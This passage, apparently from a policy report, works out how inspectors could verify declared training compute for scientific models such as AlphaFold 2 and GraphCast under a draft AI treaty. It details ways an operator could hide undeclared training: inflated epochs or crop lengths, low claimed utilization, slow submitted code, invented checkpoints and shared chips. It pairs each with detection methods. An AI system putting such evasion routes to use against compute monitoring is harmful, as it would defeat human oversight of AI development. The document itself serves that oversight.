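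Loss barely changes late in training. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for text in 2022, going from five epochs to eight lowers the predicted loss of a model the size of the protein model by only about 1%. The real drop would be smaller, because this calculation treats every repeated token as new. Chai and Xiong's best formula missed the losses in their own experiments by about 3%. An error of that size makes a run with five declared epochs hard to distinguish from one with fewer than two or more than twenty.

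Constants from another laboratory make the estimate worse. Lovelace and colleagues checked the published Chinchilla constants against 29 single-epoch runs from a different study that used the same source of text. The formula explained 71% of the variation in loss with the published constants and 99% with constants refitted to those runs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to details such as how each team prepared and tokenized the text.

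Scaling laws for proteins are even less settled. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes understanding of such laws for biological data as "exceptionally limited". *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* reports that a model with 35 million parameters, trained in a single pass on 20 million protein sequences, reached a perplexity of 11.43, compared with 10.98 for the largest ESM-2 model, which has 15 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids a model is choosing among. According to *recAMPLIFY*, an earlier protein model with 350 million parameters also matched or beat that ESM-2 model on a validation set. If models that differ in size by a factor of 40 or 400 perform almost equally well, performance can't show whether one of them trained for five epochs or eight.

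*AMix-1* (2025), however, reports that the loss of another family of protein models is precisely predictable from compute, data and size. Those models share one design and one source of data, so the law has to cover much less variation. An inspector could try to get the same regularity by having the operator train several small models with the declared data and settings, then fitting a law to the results. That law would still have to predict loss to well within 1% to distinguish five epochs from eight, and the inspector would also have to count the chip-hours used by the small runs.

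## Counting operations for scientific models that reuse their parameters

The factor of six in 6ND is correct for a model that uses each parameter once per token. Many scientific models use each parameter thousands of times on a single example. An honest operator can therefore declare a small model and a modest dataset and still need dozens of chips for weeks. An inspector who applied 6ND to that declaration would conclude that almost all of the metered compute was unexplained.

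### How a small model can need so much arithmetic

Image and weather models often use convolutions, which slide a small block of weights, called a filter, across the input. Suppose a layer has 64 filters, each three points wide and three high, and reads 64 numbers at every point. It has about 37,000 weights and performs about 7 × 10⁸ operations on a grid of 100 by 100 points. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, it performs a hundred times as many operations with the same weights.

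Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead of parameters. A connection is one use of a weight on one number. In a plain language model, each weight makes one connection per token, so this rule still gives 6ND.

Graph networks describe a system as points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), and reuse the same small networks on every node and every edge. In a model of materials, the nodes are atoms, and the edges usually join atoms closer together than some cutoff distance. Doubling that distance in a solid gives each atom about eight times as many neighbours, so the model has about eight times as many edges to process, while the number of parameters and the number of crystals in the dataset stay the same.

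Models that predict the shape of a protein reuse their parameters even more. They store a set of numbers for every pair of residues, the amino acids in the chain, so a stretch of 256 residues has 65,536 pairs. To update one pair, the model uses how both residues relate to each of the other residues, because the distances between any three have to fit together as a triangle. Updating every pair this way involves about 17 million combinations of three residues. Many of these models also feed their output back in and run the whole network again, which biologists call recycling.

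### A protein model: AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, has only 93 million parameters, according to *Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism* (2022). In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that the main training stage processed about 10 million samples, each a random stretch, or crop, of 256 residues. This took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which have two cores each. A second stage with crops of 384 residues took four more days.

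For the main stage, six times the number of parameters times the number of samples is 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Counting every residue as a token raises that to 1.4 × 10¹⁸. The estimate based on hardware is far higher. A TPU v3 chip has a peak rate of 123 trillion operations per second, so 64 of them could perform at most 4.8 × 10²¹ operations in a week. At 40% utilization, which Epoch AI suggests for networks other than language models, they would perform 1.9 × 10²¹, which is 340,000 times the figure based on samples and about 1,300 times the one based on residues.

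To find out which is closer, an inspector can count the operations in the network itself. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, give formulas for AlphaFold 3, whose pair updates are very similar. For each block of layers, the pair updates take about

operations = 12 × L³ × C + 68 × L² × C²

where L is the crop length and C is how many numbers the model stores per pair. The L³ term comes from the triangles. AlphaFold 2 stores 128 numbers per pair and has 48 main blocks, so one forward pass over 256 residues takes about 4.7 × 10¹² operations. Multiplying by three for training and by 10 million samples gives 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

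This is a minimum, because it leaves out recycling and the layers that compare the protein with related sequences. Even if including them tripled the count, the total would be less than a quarter of the hardware figure. The assumed 40% is probably much too high. When *FastFold* (2022) profiled AlphaFold training on Nvidia's A100, matrix multiplication took only 14.7% of the time.

Estimating operations from hardware time can give very different totals for models that perform the same computations. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024), an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, kept the original's computations unchanged and needed about 50,000 GPU-hours in total. If the GPUs were A100s, which peak at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 40% utilization would give 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The same utilization gives 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for all eleven days of AlphaFold 2's original training.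 The first estimate is more than seven times the second, even though the operations per sample were the same, but the number of samples may have differed. The estimates also fall on opposite sides of 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which training runs would be monitored under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

### A weather model: GraphCast

GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, predicts the weather six hours ahead and can repeat this step to forecast ten days ahead. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to count nearly every operation. The model has 36.7 million parameters. It takes as input the weather at 1,038,240 grid points, passes it to a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes and 327,660 edges, updates the mesh 16 times, and converts the result back to the grid.

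The largest calculation on the mesh is the edge update. For each edge, a small network takes as input 512 numbers about the edge and 512 about the node at each end. The network has about 1.05 million weights, so at two operations per weight, one round over all the edges takes 6.9 × 10¹¹ operations. The 16 rounds take 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, including the node updates. Moving data between grid and mesh takes another 1.7 × 10¹³, mostly because 4.7 million more edges connect the two. One forward pass therefore takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations.

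Lam and colleagues trained the model with 32 examples per update. It predicted a single step in each of the first 300,000 updates and a chain of steps in the last 11,000, with the chain growing from two steps to twelve. Counting every step for every example gives about 12 million forward passes, which puts the training compute at 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The software also repeated some arithmetic to save memory. If it repeated every forward pass once, the chips performed about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

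The training took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak rate of 275 trillion operations per second. Here is how the estimates compare:

| | AlphaFold 2, main stage | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 93 million | 36.7 million |
| Samples | About 10 million | About 10 million |
| Chips and time | 64 TPU v3, 7 days | 32 TPU v4, about 28 days |
| 6 × parameters × samples | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
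| Hardware figure at 40% utilization | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Hardware figure ÷ 6ND figure | 340,000 | 3.9 million |
| Count from the architecture | At least 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At 40% utilization, a single TPU v4 would need 20 seconds to perform the number of operations that 6ND gives for GraphCast's training. The actual training run used about 21,500 chip-hours.

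Redefining a sample doesn't fix the 6ND formula, which can give too high or too low a figure depending on what the operator counts as a sample. If an operator declared every grid point as a token, 6ND would give 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for GraphCast, about 2.6 times too much. This is because roughly four fifths of the parameters are in the 16 mesh updates, which the model applies to the mesh instead of the million-point grid.

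### Counting from the architecture

Erben and colleagues recommend 6ND in most cases, with a more detailed calculation when the hardware-based estimate differs a lot from it. That order suits a reporting rule, but for an exemption, a large difference could also come from a second job. The inspector should therefore do the detailed count for any model that reuses its parameters, even if the two estimates agree.

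The inspector first uses the declared architecture to count the operations in one forward pass, layer by layer. The inspector then checks this count by running the model on a real sample with a profiler, a tool that counts operations as the model runs. Finally, the inspector multiplies the count by three for training, by the number of samples in an epoch and by the number of epochs, and adds any repeated passes.

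In its current method page, *Estimation*, Epoch AI also prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware where it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually need an assumed utilization. But its standard of accuracy is too loose for an inspection, since even the estimates it labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

Published formulas need checking too. Epoch AI's older guide has the correct formula for convolutions in its table but a wrong one in its worked example. The example gives 1.02 × 10¹² operations for a layer that takes about 1.6 × 10⁸, which is about 6,400 times too many. Epoch's newer page repeats the wrong formula. An inspector who used it would greatly overestimate how much computation the operator had done.

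Qiang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Protenix-Mini+*, count 1,500 × L³ + 1.1 million × L² operations for one block of a protein model. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the same count with 128 numbers per pair. However, the separate parts that Qiang and colleagues list add up to an L² term of about 1.45 million × L². Using this larger term raises the total count by 20% for a crop of 384 residues (L = 384).

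Epoch AI found that profilers can also be very inaccurate, partly because they ignore operations they have no rule for. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count two, so the result is half what it should be. Profilers are also likely to miss custom software written for a single operation, and developers of protein models write a lot of it. Such software may also do more calculations than the architecture requires. *TurboPairFormer* (2026), which presents a faster version of triangle attention (one of the two kinds of triangle update), describes earlier versions that compute some values three times. A counter on the chip would include those repeats, which a count from the architecture would miss.

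Profiling the model at two input sizes can reveal such errors. By the formula above, the pair updates should take about five times as many operations for 512 residues as for 256. If the profiler shows only about four times as many, it may be missing the triangle operations, the only part that grows with the cube of the length.

### Which declared figures the inspector must check

A model that reuses its parameters adds several settings to the usual declaration, and exaggerating any of them creates room for undeclared work:

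| Setting | Exaggeration | Increase in implied compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples or epochs | Twice the true number | 2 times |
| Crop length | 512 residues instead of 256 | 5 times, for the pair updates |
| Weather grid | Half the true spacing | 2.7 times for GraphCast with the same mesh, 4 times with a finer mesh as well |
| Forecast steps | 12 in every update, instead of GraphCast's real schedule | 10 times |
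| Recycling | Four passes instead of one | 2 times if training adjusts the weights for the last pass only, 4 times if for all |

*TurboPairFormer* notes that doubling the crop length makes triangle attention take eight times as much compute. Compute for the pair updates as a whole grows less at ordinary lengths, because the L² term is larger than the L³ term up to about 725 residues.

Recycling is easy to overcount. If training adjusts the weights using only the last pass, each earlier pass requires just a forward pass, which takes a third of the computation of a full training pass. Jumper and colleagues report that recycling added only a little training time, which is consistent with this. The inspector also has to check that the operator declared the settings used for training, not prediction. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' models recycle ten times by default when predicting a structure.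 They then refine the positions of the atoms in 200 steps, and by Qiang and colleagues' formula each step takes about 7% of the computation of a pass through the main blocks for a 384-residue crop. An operator who used these settings in a training declaration could overstate the computation many times over.

Most of these settings, like the number of epochs, leave no trace in the finished model, so the inspector has to look for evidence elsewhere. A model trained on crops of 256 residues has the same layout as one trained on crops of 512, and GraphCast's weights would also fit a finer grid.

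The dataset puts some limits on the input size a developer can plausibly declare. If the longest protein in it has 400 residues, a crop of 512 would be partly padding. For weather data, an inspector can read the stored resolution from the files. GraphCast's source data has a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, so a declared grid finer than that would need explaining.

Chip memory also limits the length of crops and forecast chains. The memory needed for pairs grows with the square of the crop length. Lam and colleagues could fit only one GraphCast example on each 32-gigabyte chip, and had to repeat arithmetic to fit twelve forecast steps. If an operator declares a crop or forecast chain too large for one chip, the inspector should ask how the software divided it between chips.

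The time per update is probably the most useful evidence. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues retrained Boltz-1, an open model of the AlphaFold 3 type, first on crops of 384 tokens and then on crops of 512. Their totals imply about 7.9 GPU-minutes per update at 384 tokens and 12.6 at 512, an increase of 60%. The formula predicts that the operations in the pair updates should double. A smaller rise in total time is plausible because the rest of the model grows more slowly and chips may run more efficiently on larger inputs. If the operator had declared longer crops but the log showed no rise, the inspector would have good reason to doubt the declaration. The inspector could also run a few updates at the declared settings and compare the times.

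Accuracy is a poor guide to the length of training here, as it is for sequence models. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the total, and about 95% in 2,500. An operator could stop at that point, declare the full 50,000 GPU-hours, and have a model that looked nearly finished by the usual score. More specific tests might expose this, since Ahdritz and colleagues found that models with short training failed to learn uncommon structural elements, and that the later stage with longer crops mainly trained the model to satisfy chemical constraints.

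The operation count also depends on the network's design, since newer designs avoid some of the most compute-intensive operations. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues removed triangle attention and a smaller component from Boltz-1. By their formulas, this eliminates about 42% of the operations in the pair updates at 384 tokens. GPU time fell by about a third, while accuracy on the main test set stayed the same. *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026) goes further, replacing the triangle operations with one whose compute grows only slightly faster than the square of the length. An operator who declared the older design but trained a less compute-intensive one would have compute left over. Checking the saved model helps detect this, because the removed layers' weights would be missing.

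The declaration must also include the number of models trained. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of AlphaFold 2 from different random starting points. The training data for the final models included structures that an earlier model had predicted for about 356,000 sequences. The eleven days cover one complete training run, so they understate the compute used for the whole system.

### How large published scientific runs are

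Even with 40% utilization, AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast each come to less than 10²² FLOP, so neither would need a report or an exemption under the draft treaty. Small protein language models, which read sequences without building pairs, are in the same range. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) lists 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for one model with 120 million parameters and 6 × 10²¹ for the older ProtBERT. For a version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters, it gives a range of 9 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP from two methods, one of them 6ND. An inspector should expect this close agreement for a model that uses each weight once per token.

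The largest biology models are also sequence models. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale with 98 billion parameters, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and processed about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so 6ND gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both training runs exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and would have needed an exemption.

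For models that reuse their parameters, the hardware figure and the operation count can differ much more, but the runs have so far been too small for this to matter much. The gap between GraphCast's hardware figure and its operation count is 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the monitoring threshold. A weather model needing a hundred times as much compute would itself take only about 10²³ FLOP, well within the draft treaty's ceiling. But the same eightfold gap would then be 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times what the treaty would allow for further training of an existing model.

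## How hardware utilization links chip-hours to operations

The eightfold gap in the GraphCast example comes from the single assumption that the chips ran at 40% utilization. An inspector who has counted the operations in a declared run needs a utilization figure to convert them into chip-hours. A figure that is too low leaves room for an undeclared second training job, while one that is too high makes an honest laboratory appear to have run one.

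### The hardware formula

The usual way to estimate computation from hardware is to multiply four numbers:

operations = chips × time × peak rate × utilization

The European Commission uses this formula in its guidelines, and Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for regulators because it works for any training technique. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes the same formula for checking how much computation cloud companies supply to each customer.

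An inspector can count the chips, meter the time and look up the peak rate. Utilization is harder to establish, so people often assume a default value, which can be far off. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes 50% for a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would need that much computation only if it processed about 110 trillion tokens. No other model on the Commission's list processed more than 36 trillion, and even that many would imply a utilization of only 16%. The true utilization was probably far below 50%, unless the chip-hours include other work.

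The word "utilization" also causes confusion. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilization", the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. This figure can be 100% for a job with a model utilization (MFU) of 20%, so an inspector should ask which of the two an operator has declared.

### From declared operations to explained chip-hours

The rule from Baker and colleagues in the first section turns this formula around:

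explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × reference utilization)

The reference utilization is the highest MFU that the operator could reasonably have achieved, which may be higher than the operator claims. The inspector subtracts the explained chip-hours from the metered chip-hours, and the operator has to account for the rest.

Suppose the operator of the protein model declares 30% utilization, but 50% was achievable on the same chips. The run implies 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about 5,060 chip-hours at the peak rate. At 30% it takes about 16,850 chip-hours, and at 50% about 10,110. The rule therefore explains 60% of the metered time and leaves 40%, or 6,740 chip-hours, unexplained. The size of the model makes no difference to that share, which is always

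unexplained share = 1 − declared utilization ÷ reference utilization

At 50% utilization, the unexplained chip-hours could support another 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This is two thirds of the declared run's compute and is above the threshold for monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The same proportion of an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly seven times what the draft allows for further training of an existing model.

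A reference that is too low causes the opposite error. If the inspector uses 40% and the operator secretly reaches 50%, training the protein model takes 10,110 chip-hours, but the rule attributes 12,640 to it. The operator can spend the other 2,530 on something else without leaving any chip-hours unexplained. This is why Baker and colleagues want the inspector to estimate utilization high.

### What real training runs achieve

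Language models typically train at 20% to 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues. Baker and colleagues give a wider range for AI work in general, from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. They describe about 50% as common for training, but several recent runs were well below that.

| Training run | Model utilization |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 language models, on H100s | 38–43% |
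| Beam, a 2026 language model with 501 billion parameters | 21%, or 18% including the slow start after restarts |
| EngGPT2, a 2026 language model, on A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| EngGPT2, post-training | About 8% |

The Llama range comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which uses it to convert operations into GPU-hours. The Beam figures are from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026) reports the pre-training averages directly. The 8% follows from the 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 4,000 GPU-hours it reports for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour.

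Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Such models tend to have lower utilization because chips spend more time sending data to each other. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that average utilization in small models fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. The models with 32 experts needed a median of 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as otherwise matched models with one. *Hugging Carbon* cites cases in which utilization dropped below 10%.

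Utilization can be even lower for scientific models. By the operation count in the previous section, GraphCast performed 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in about 21,500 chip-hours, or 5% of the chips' peak. The same calculation for AlphaFold 2's main training stage gives at least 3%, because the count left out part of the network. With a 50% reference, Baker and colleagues' rule would account for only a tenth of GraphCast's chip-hours. The models date from 2021 and 2022, and newer ones of the same kinds may do better because developers have since written faster software for them. But an inspector shouldn't apply a figure from language models to scientific models without further evidence.

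### Two published runs reconciled

Few developers publish enough information to compare a model's operation count with its chip-hours. Meta did for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents five Romanian language models, gives operations and chip-hours for all five combined, and tokens per second for individual models.

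| | Llama 3.1 405B | Neurograf v1, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (6ND) to 4.06 × 10²⁵ (detailed count) | 9.06 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours | 30.84 million | 5,682 |
| Operations possible at peak rate | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Implied utilization | 35–37% | 45% |
| Chip-hours explained at a 50% reference | 69–74% | About 90% |

For Llama, the implied utilization is slightly lower than the 38–43% that Meta measured. The measured figure describes training when it runs smoothly, while the chip-hours probably include time lost to crashes and some later stages of training. The two figures are close enough to rule out any large error in the declared tokens or parameters. But an analyst who assumed 50% utilization would be left with 8 to 9.5 million unexplained chip-hours, at least three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. Meta has some of the most experienced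 engineers in the industry, and its training still fell this far short of 50%, so a shortfall of that size is weak evidence of a hidden job.

The Neurograf total may not be an independent check on chip-hours, because a developer can calculate total operations from chip-hours and measured utilization. If so, dividing the total by the chip-hours only recovers the utilization the developer used. *EngGPT2* calculated its compute by multiplying GPU-hours by the peak rate and the observed utilization. An inspector can't use such a figure to test chip-hours and has to calculate operations from model size and token count instead.

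For Neurograf, utilization can be calculated from the number of tokens processed per second. The largest model has 6 billion parameters and processed about 45,000 tokens per second on four H100s. By 6ND, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 41% of the four chips' combined peak, which is consistent with the overall 45%. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, processed 664,000 tokens per second, but each token took so little arithmetic that utilization was only about 16%. Utilization therefore differed by a factor of 2.5 for the same team on the same chips. Many exempt scientific models will be closer in size to the smallest model than to the largest.

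A reconciliation can also reveal inconsistencies. *EngGPT2* reports about 2,000 GPU-hours for a stage that took about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs. If all 512 had been busy throughout, the total would have been over 10,000 GPU-hours. The stage may have used fewer GPUs for much of that time, as "up to" allows, and an operator's job log would show whether it did.

### Number formats and peak rates

An inspector can't interpret a utilization figure without knowing which peak rate it refers to. Kimpson and colleagues list the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, 156 trillion for a reduced 32-bit format called TF32, and 19.5 trillion for ordinary 32-bit numbers. If a scientific model needs full 32-bit precision, even perfectly efficient software would reach only 6% of the 16-bit peak.

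The choice of peak rate changes the estimated utilization of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training run by a factor of two. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak rates but slower links between chips. The software did most of its matrix arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run, which is 35% of what the chips could have done in those hours at their 16-bit peak rate and 17% of what they could have done at their 8-bit peak rate. At a reference utilization of 50%, that computation accounts for 69% of the chip-hours using the 16-bit peak and 35% using the 8-bit peak.

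When a job mixes number formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak rate of the smallest one, accepting that this may overestimate the computation. That is cautious for a reporting threshold. In Baker and colleagues' rule, the same choice would leave about two thirds of DeepSeek's chip-hours unexplained, because halving the size of the numbers doubles the peak rate without speeding up the network between chips. The inspector therefore needs a separate reference utilization for each format.

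Newer chips also support 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, so utilization can exceed 100%. An inspector can use the same peak to test a declared number format. In the paper's example, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 5.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, and Nvidia's GB200 has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. No 16-bit run of that model could process more than about 43,200 tokens per second per chip, so if the logs record a higher rate, the operator must have used numbers with fewer bits. According to the paper, Nvidia's headline rate for this chip is twice as high because it applies to matrices in which half the entries are zero. An inspector who used the headline rate would calculate that an honest declaration accounts for only half as many chip-hours as it actually does.

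An operator can also make a training run appear to need more chip-hours by declaring a slower number format than the one used. On an A100, declaring TF32 while training with 16-bit numbers would double the chip-hours that the declaration explains. The inspector should therefore verify the format, along with crop length and epochs.

### Repeated operations

The Commission's guidelines, like MFU, exclude arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory, whereas hardware utilization (HFU) includes it. The compute figure an operator prepares for European regulators will therefore be lower than the number of operations the chips performed.

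Baker and colleagues' second method deals with these repeats directly. The inspector estimates how many operations the chips performed, using measurements such as power draw, and compares the result with

explained hardware operations = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

In the example from the first section, hardware utilization was 53% and model utilization 40%, a ratio of 1.33. At that ratio, the declared 1.8 × 10²² FLOP account for 2.4 × 10²² hardware operations. If the inspector assumes no operations were repeated, the ratio is 1 and a quarter of the hardware operations are unexplained. If the inspector accepts a ratio of 1.5 without checking it, the operator could hide up to 3 × 10²¹ undeclared operations.

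Baker and colleagues would set a cap on the ratio in advance and require operators to stay below it. They expect that a cap of 1, which would ban all repeats, would make training substantially less efficient. They also warn against demanding the highest MFU and forbidding repeats in the same run, because training software often reaches its highest MFU by repeating some arithmetic.

The chip-hour method is easier to apply because it needs only a count of active chips. Estimating hardware operations from energy use requires knowing the energy per operation, which varies far more than a chip's peak rate does.

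### Two jobs on one chip

Counting chip-hours doesn't reveal whether a second job is sharing the chip. A training run at 53% hardware utilization leaves 47% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, and a second job could use some of it without adding chip-hours. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure utilization separately for several processes on one GPU, or distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit use of a finished model on the same device.

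Kimpson and colleagues give an upper limit for the second job. If declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, hidden work can take up at most

(1 − h) × γ

where γ is the peak rate of the hidden job's number format divided by that of the declared job's. For the protein model, h is 0.53. If the hidden job uses 8-bit numbers, γ is 2, and the limit is 94% of the chips' 16-bit capacity. Over 12,640 chip-hours, that comes to 4.2 × 10²² operations, more than twice the declared training.

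No real job could get close to this limit. A training program leaves the arithmetic units idle in short gaps while it waits for data, and a second program would compete for the same memory and network, slowing the first. Erben and colleagues think that sharing chips is probably rare in frontier training because both programs have to fit in memory. A small scientific model leaves more memory free, so that argument is weaker here. The inspector could require exempt jobs to run alone on their chips, but would need evidence from the software or from power readings that the operator complied.

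### Four ways to choose the reference utilization

The inspector can take the reference from four places, and each tends to err in its own direction.

| Basis | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The operator's forecast | Too low, if the operator wants spare capacity |
| Comparable runs | Either way, depending on how similar they are |
| Performance modelling | Too high, if the model leaves out real delays |
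| Re-execution of training segments | Too low, if the operator supplies slow code |

The operator's utilization forecast takes almost no effort to collect, and it stops the operator from inventing a low figure after the run. It doesn't help if the operator plans a second job from the start, because the forecast would then be low too.

Comparable runs provide a rough check on the forecast. Baker and colleagues suggest using the highest utilization known from similar workloads and clusters, including confidential figures. The runs need to be very similar, because the Neurograf and mixture-of-experts results show that changing only a model's size or its number of experts can shift utilization by a factor of about two. A new kind of scientific model may have no comparable runs.

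A performance model predicts how long a program should take from its operations, its memory traffic and the speed of the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect this to be more precise than comparison, but they list it as an unsolved research problem and warn that large errors may remain. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) timed convolutional layers, which are common in image and weather models, and found that the number of operations did not reliably predict how long they took. Time rose in jumps as the layers grew, and in one series it suddenly fell at around 480 input channels. One reason is that Nvidia's software switches between several ways of doing the same calculation. A performance model for a weather network would have to predict those switches too.

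With re-execution, the inspector reruns part of the declared training and times it. This takes more work than the three alternatives, but it is the only one that measures the operator's own program.

### Re-execution, step by step

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal to use re-execution to enforce rules on AI training. It adapts "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues developed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. Shavit wanted to establish what an operator had trained. Timing the re-executed segments turns the same procedure into a test of utilization.

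1. Before training, the operator fixes the code, settings, random seed and order of the data, and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of them.
2. During training, the operator saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each must include the optimizer's state, the running averages that determine the next adjustment to the parameters.
3. Afterwards, the operator submits fingerprints of all the checkpoints. Only then does the inspector choose which intervals to test.
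4. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, the inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of an interval and trains on the declared batches up to the next one.
5. The inspector compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones. They won't match exactly, because small hardware effects make even two honest runs drift apart, so the test allows a tolerance that depends on the number of steps.
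6. The inspector records the average time per step and multiplies it by the declared number of steps and chips to get the expected chip-hours.

In the first section, the meters recorded 20,000 chip-hours for the protein model, and the inspector couldn't distinguish a slow run from a fast run plus a hidden one. Suppose training took a million steps on 64 chips. At 40% utilization, each step takes 0.71 seconds and the run takes 12,640 chip-hours. To use all 20,000 chip-hours, each step would have to take 1.13 seconds. If the inspector reruns the training and each step takes 0.71 seconds, the declared training can't account for the other 7,360 chip-hours.

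For the timing to be valid, the inspector needs the same type and number of chips as the operator used, with an equally fast network. A smaller cluster may be enough to check the parameters, but it won't reproduce the delays between 64 chips. Temperature also affects throughput. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3's training. That variation is negligible for the protein model, but 2% of an exempt 10²⁴ FLOP run is 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the size at which the draft treaty starts monitoring.

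Re-execution also tests the declared number of epochs. Suppose an operator ran five epochs, declared eight, and invented the checkpoints for the other three. Three eighths of the intervals would be false. If every false interval fails the comparison, testing five random intervals has about a 90% chance of detecting the false declaration.

The overhead depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Five intervals amount to 6% of the eight declared epochs with ten checkpoints per epoch, and 0.6% with a hundred. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. For frontier models, each checkpoint can take up terabytes, so saving them often is expensive. A model with 3 billion parameters needs only about 36 gigabytes per checkpoint with typical settings, so the method suits small exempt models better than the large ones it was designed for.

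Sampling takes even less computation when checking a finished model's answers, because the inspector can test each answer separately. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that random checks would take about 0.001% of a large service's daily computation, or up to 0.16% under pessimistic assumptions. A training sample can't be that small because the inspector has to repeat every step between two checkpoints.

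Comparing parameters also has limits. Researchers have published ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and later versions still rely on rules of thumb without a security proof. Baker and colleagues add that random samples would probably miss a record assembled from separate runs, because only the few intervals where the pieces meet would fail the comparison. They recommend combining re-execution with tests that need little compute and can be run on every interval, such as the memorization test described earlier.

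### When the sampled code is itself slow

Re-execution shows how long the submitted code takes, but not whether the operator used the same code during the original training or whether the job needed to take that long. If the code wastes time, the rerun will be slow too, and the measured utilization will support the operator's low figure.

Legitimate versions of the same training software can differ widely in speed. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, made training up to 1.71 times faster on the same supercomputer by rewriting parts of the software. An operator who trained with software that much faster than the version given to the inspector would have 42% of the chip-hours free for other work, and both versions could produce matching checkpoints.

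Baker and colleagues propose checking the code for useless calculations, but code can also be slow without them, for example because it moves data inefficiently or sends it in small pieces. The inspector should therefore also compare the rerun's timing with similar runs or a performance model. If the rerun reaches 15% utilization and comparable programs reach 40%, the inspector has good reason to ask why. Kimpson and colleagues show that re-execution also narrows the range of energy that declared work could have used, though this too depends on the operator having run the submitted code.

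### Honest laboratories with slow software

If the inspector bases the reference on the operator's own code, an operator can hide computation by submitting slow code. However, a reference based on the best code available puts honest but inefficient laboratories under suspicion, and under the draft treaty they might have to switch off their chips.

This is a particular problem for the groups most likely to seek an exemption. A university team that builds a new protein model may have one engineer for the training software, while a frontier company has dozens. Its network may also contain unusual operations that nobody has written fast code for. In the 30% example, this team's accounts would show the same unexplained 40% of chip-hours as those of an operator running a second job.

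Baker and colleagues offer two remedies. The inspector should use the highest utilization achievable in practice, which is well below the theoretical limit of 100%. If an operator can't reach that level, experts should help improve its software, perhaps in return for a share of the operator's savings. A speed-up of 1.71 times, as in the Aurora work, would raise a run's utilization from 29% to 50% and close almost the whole gap in the example.

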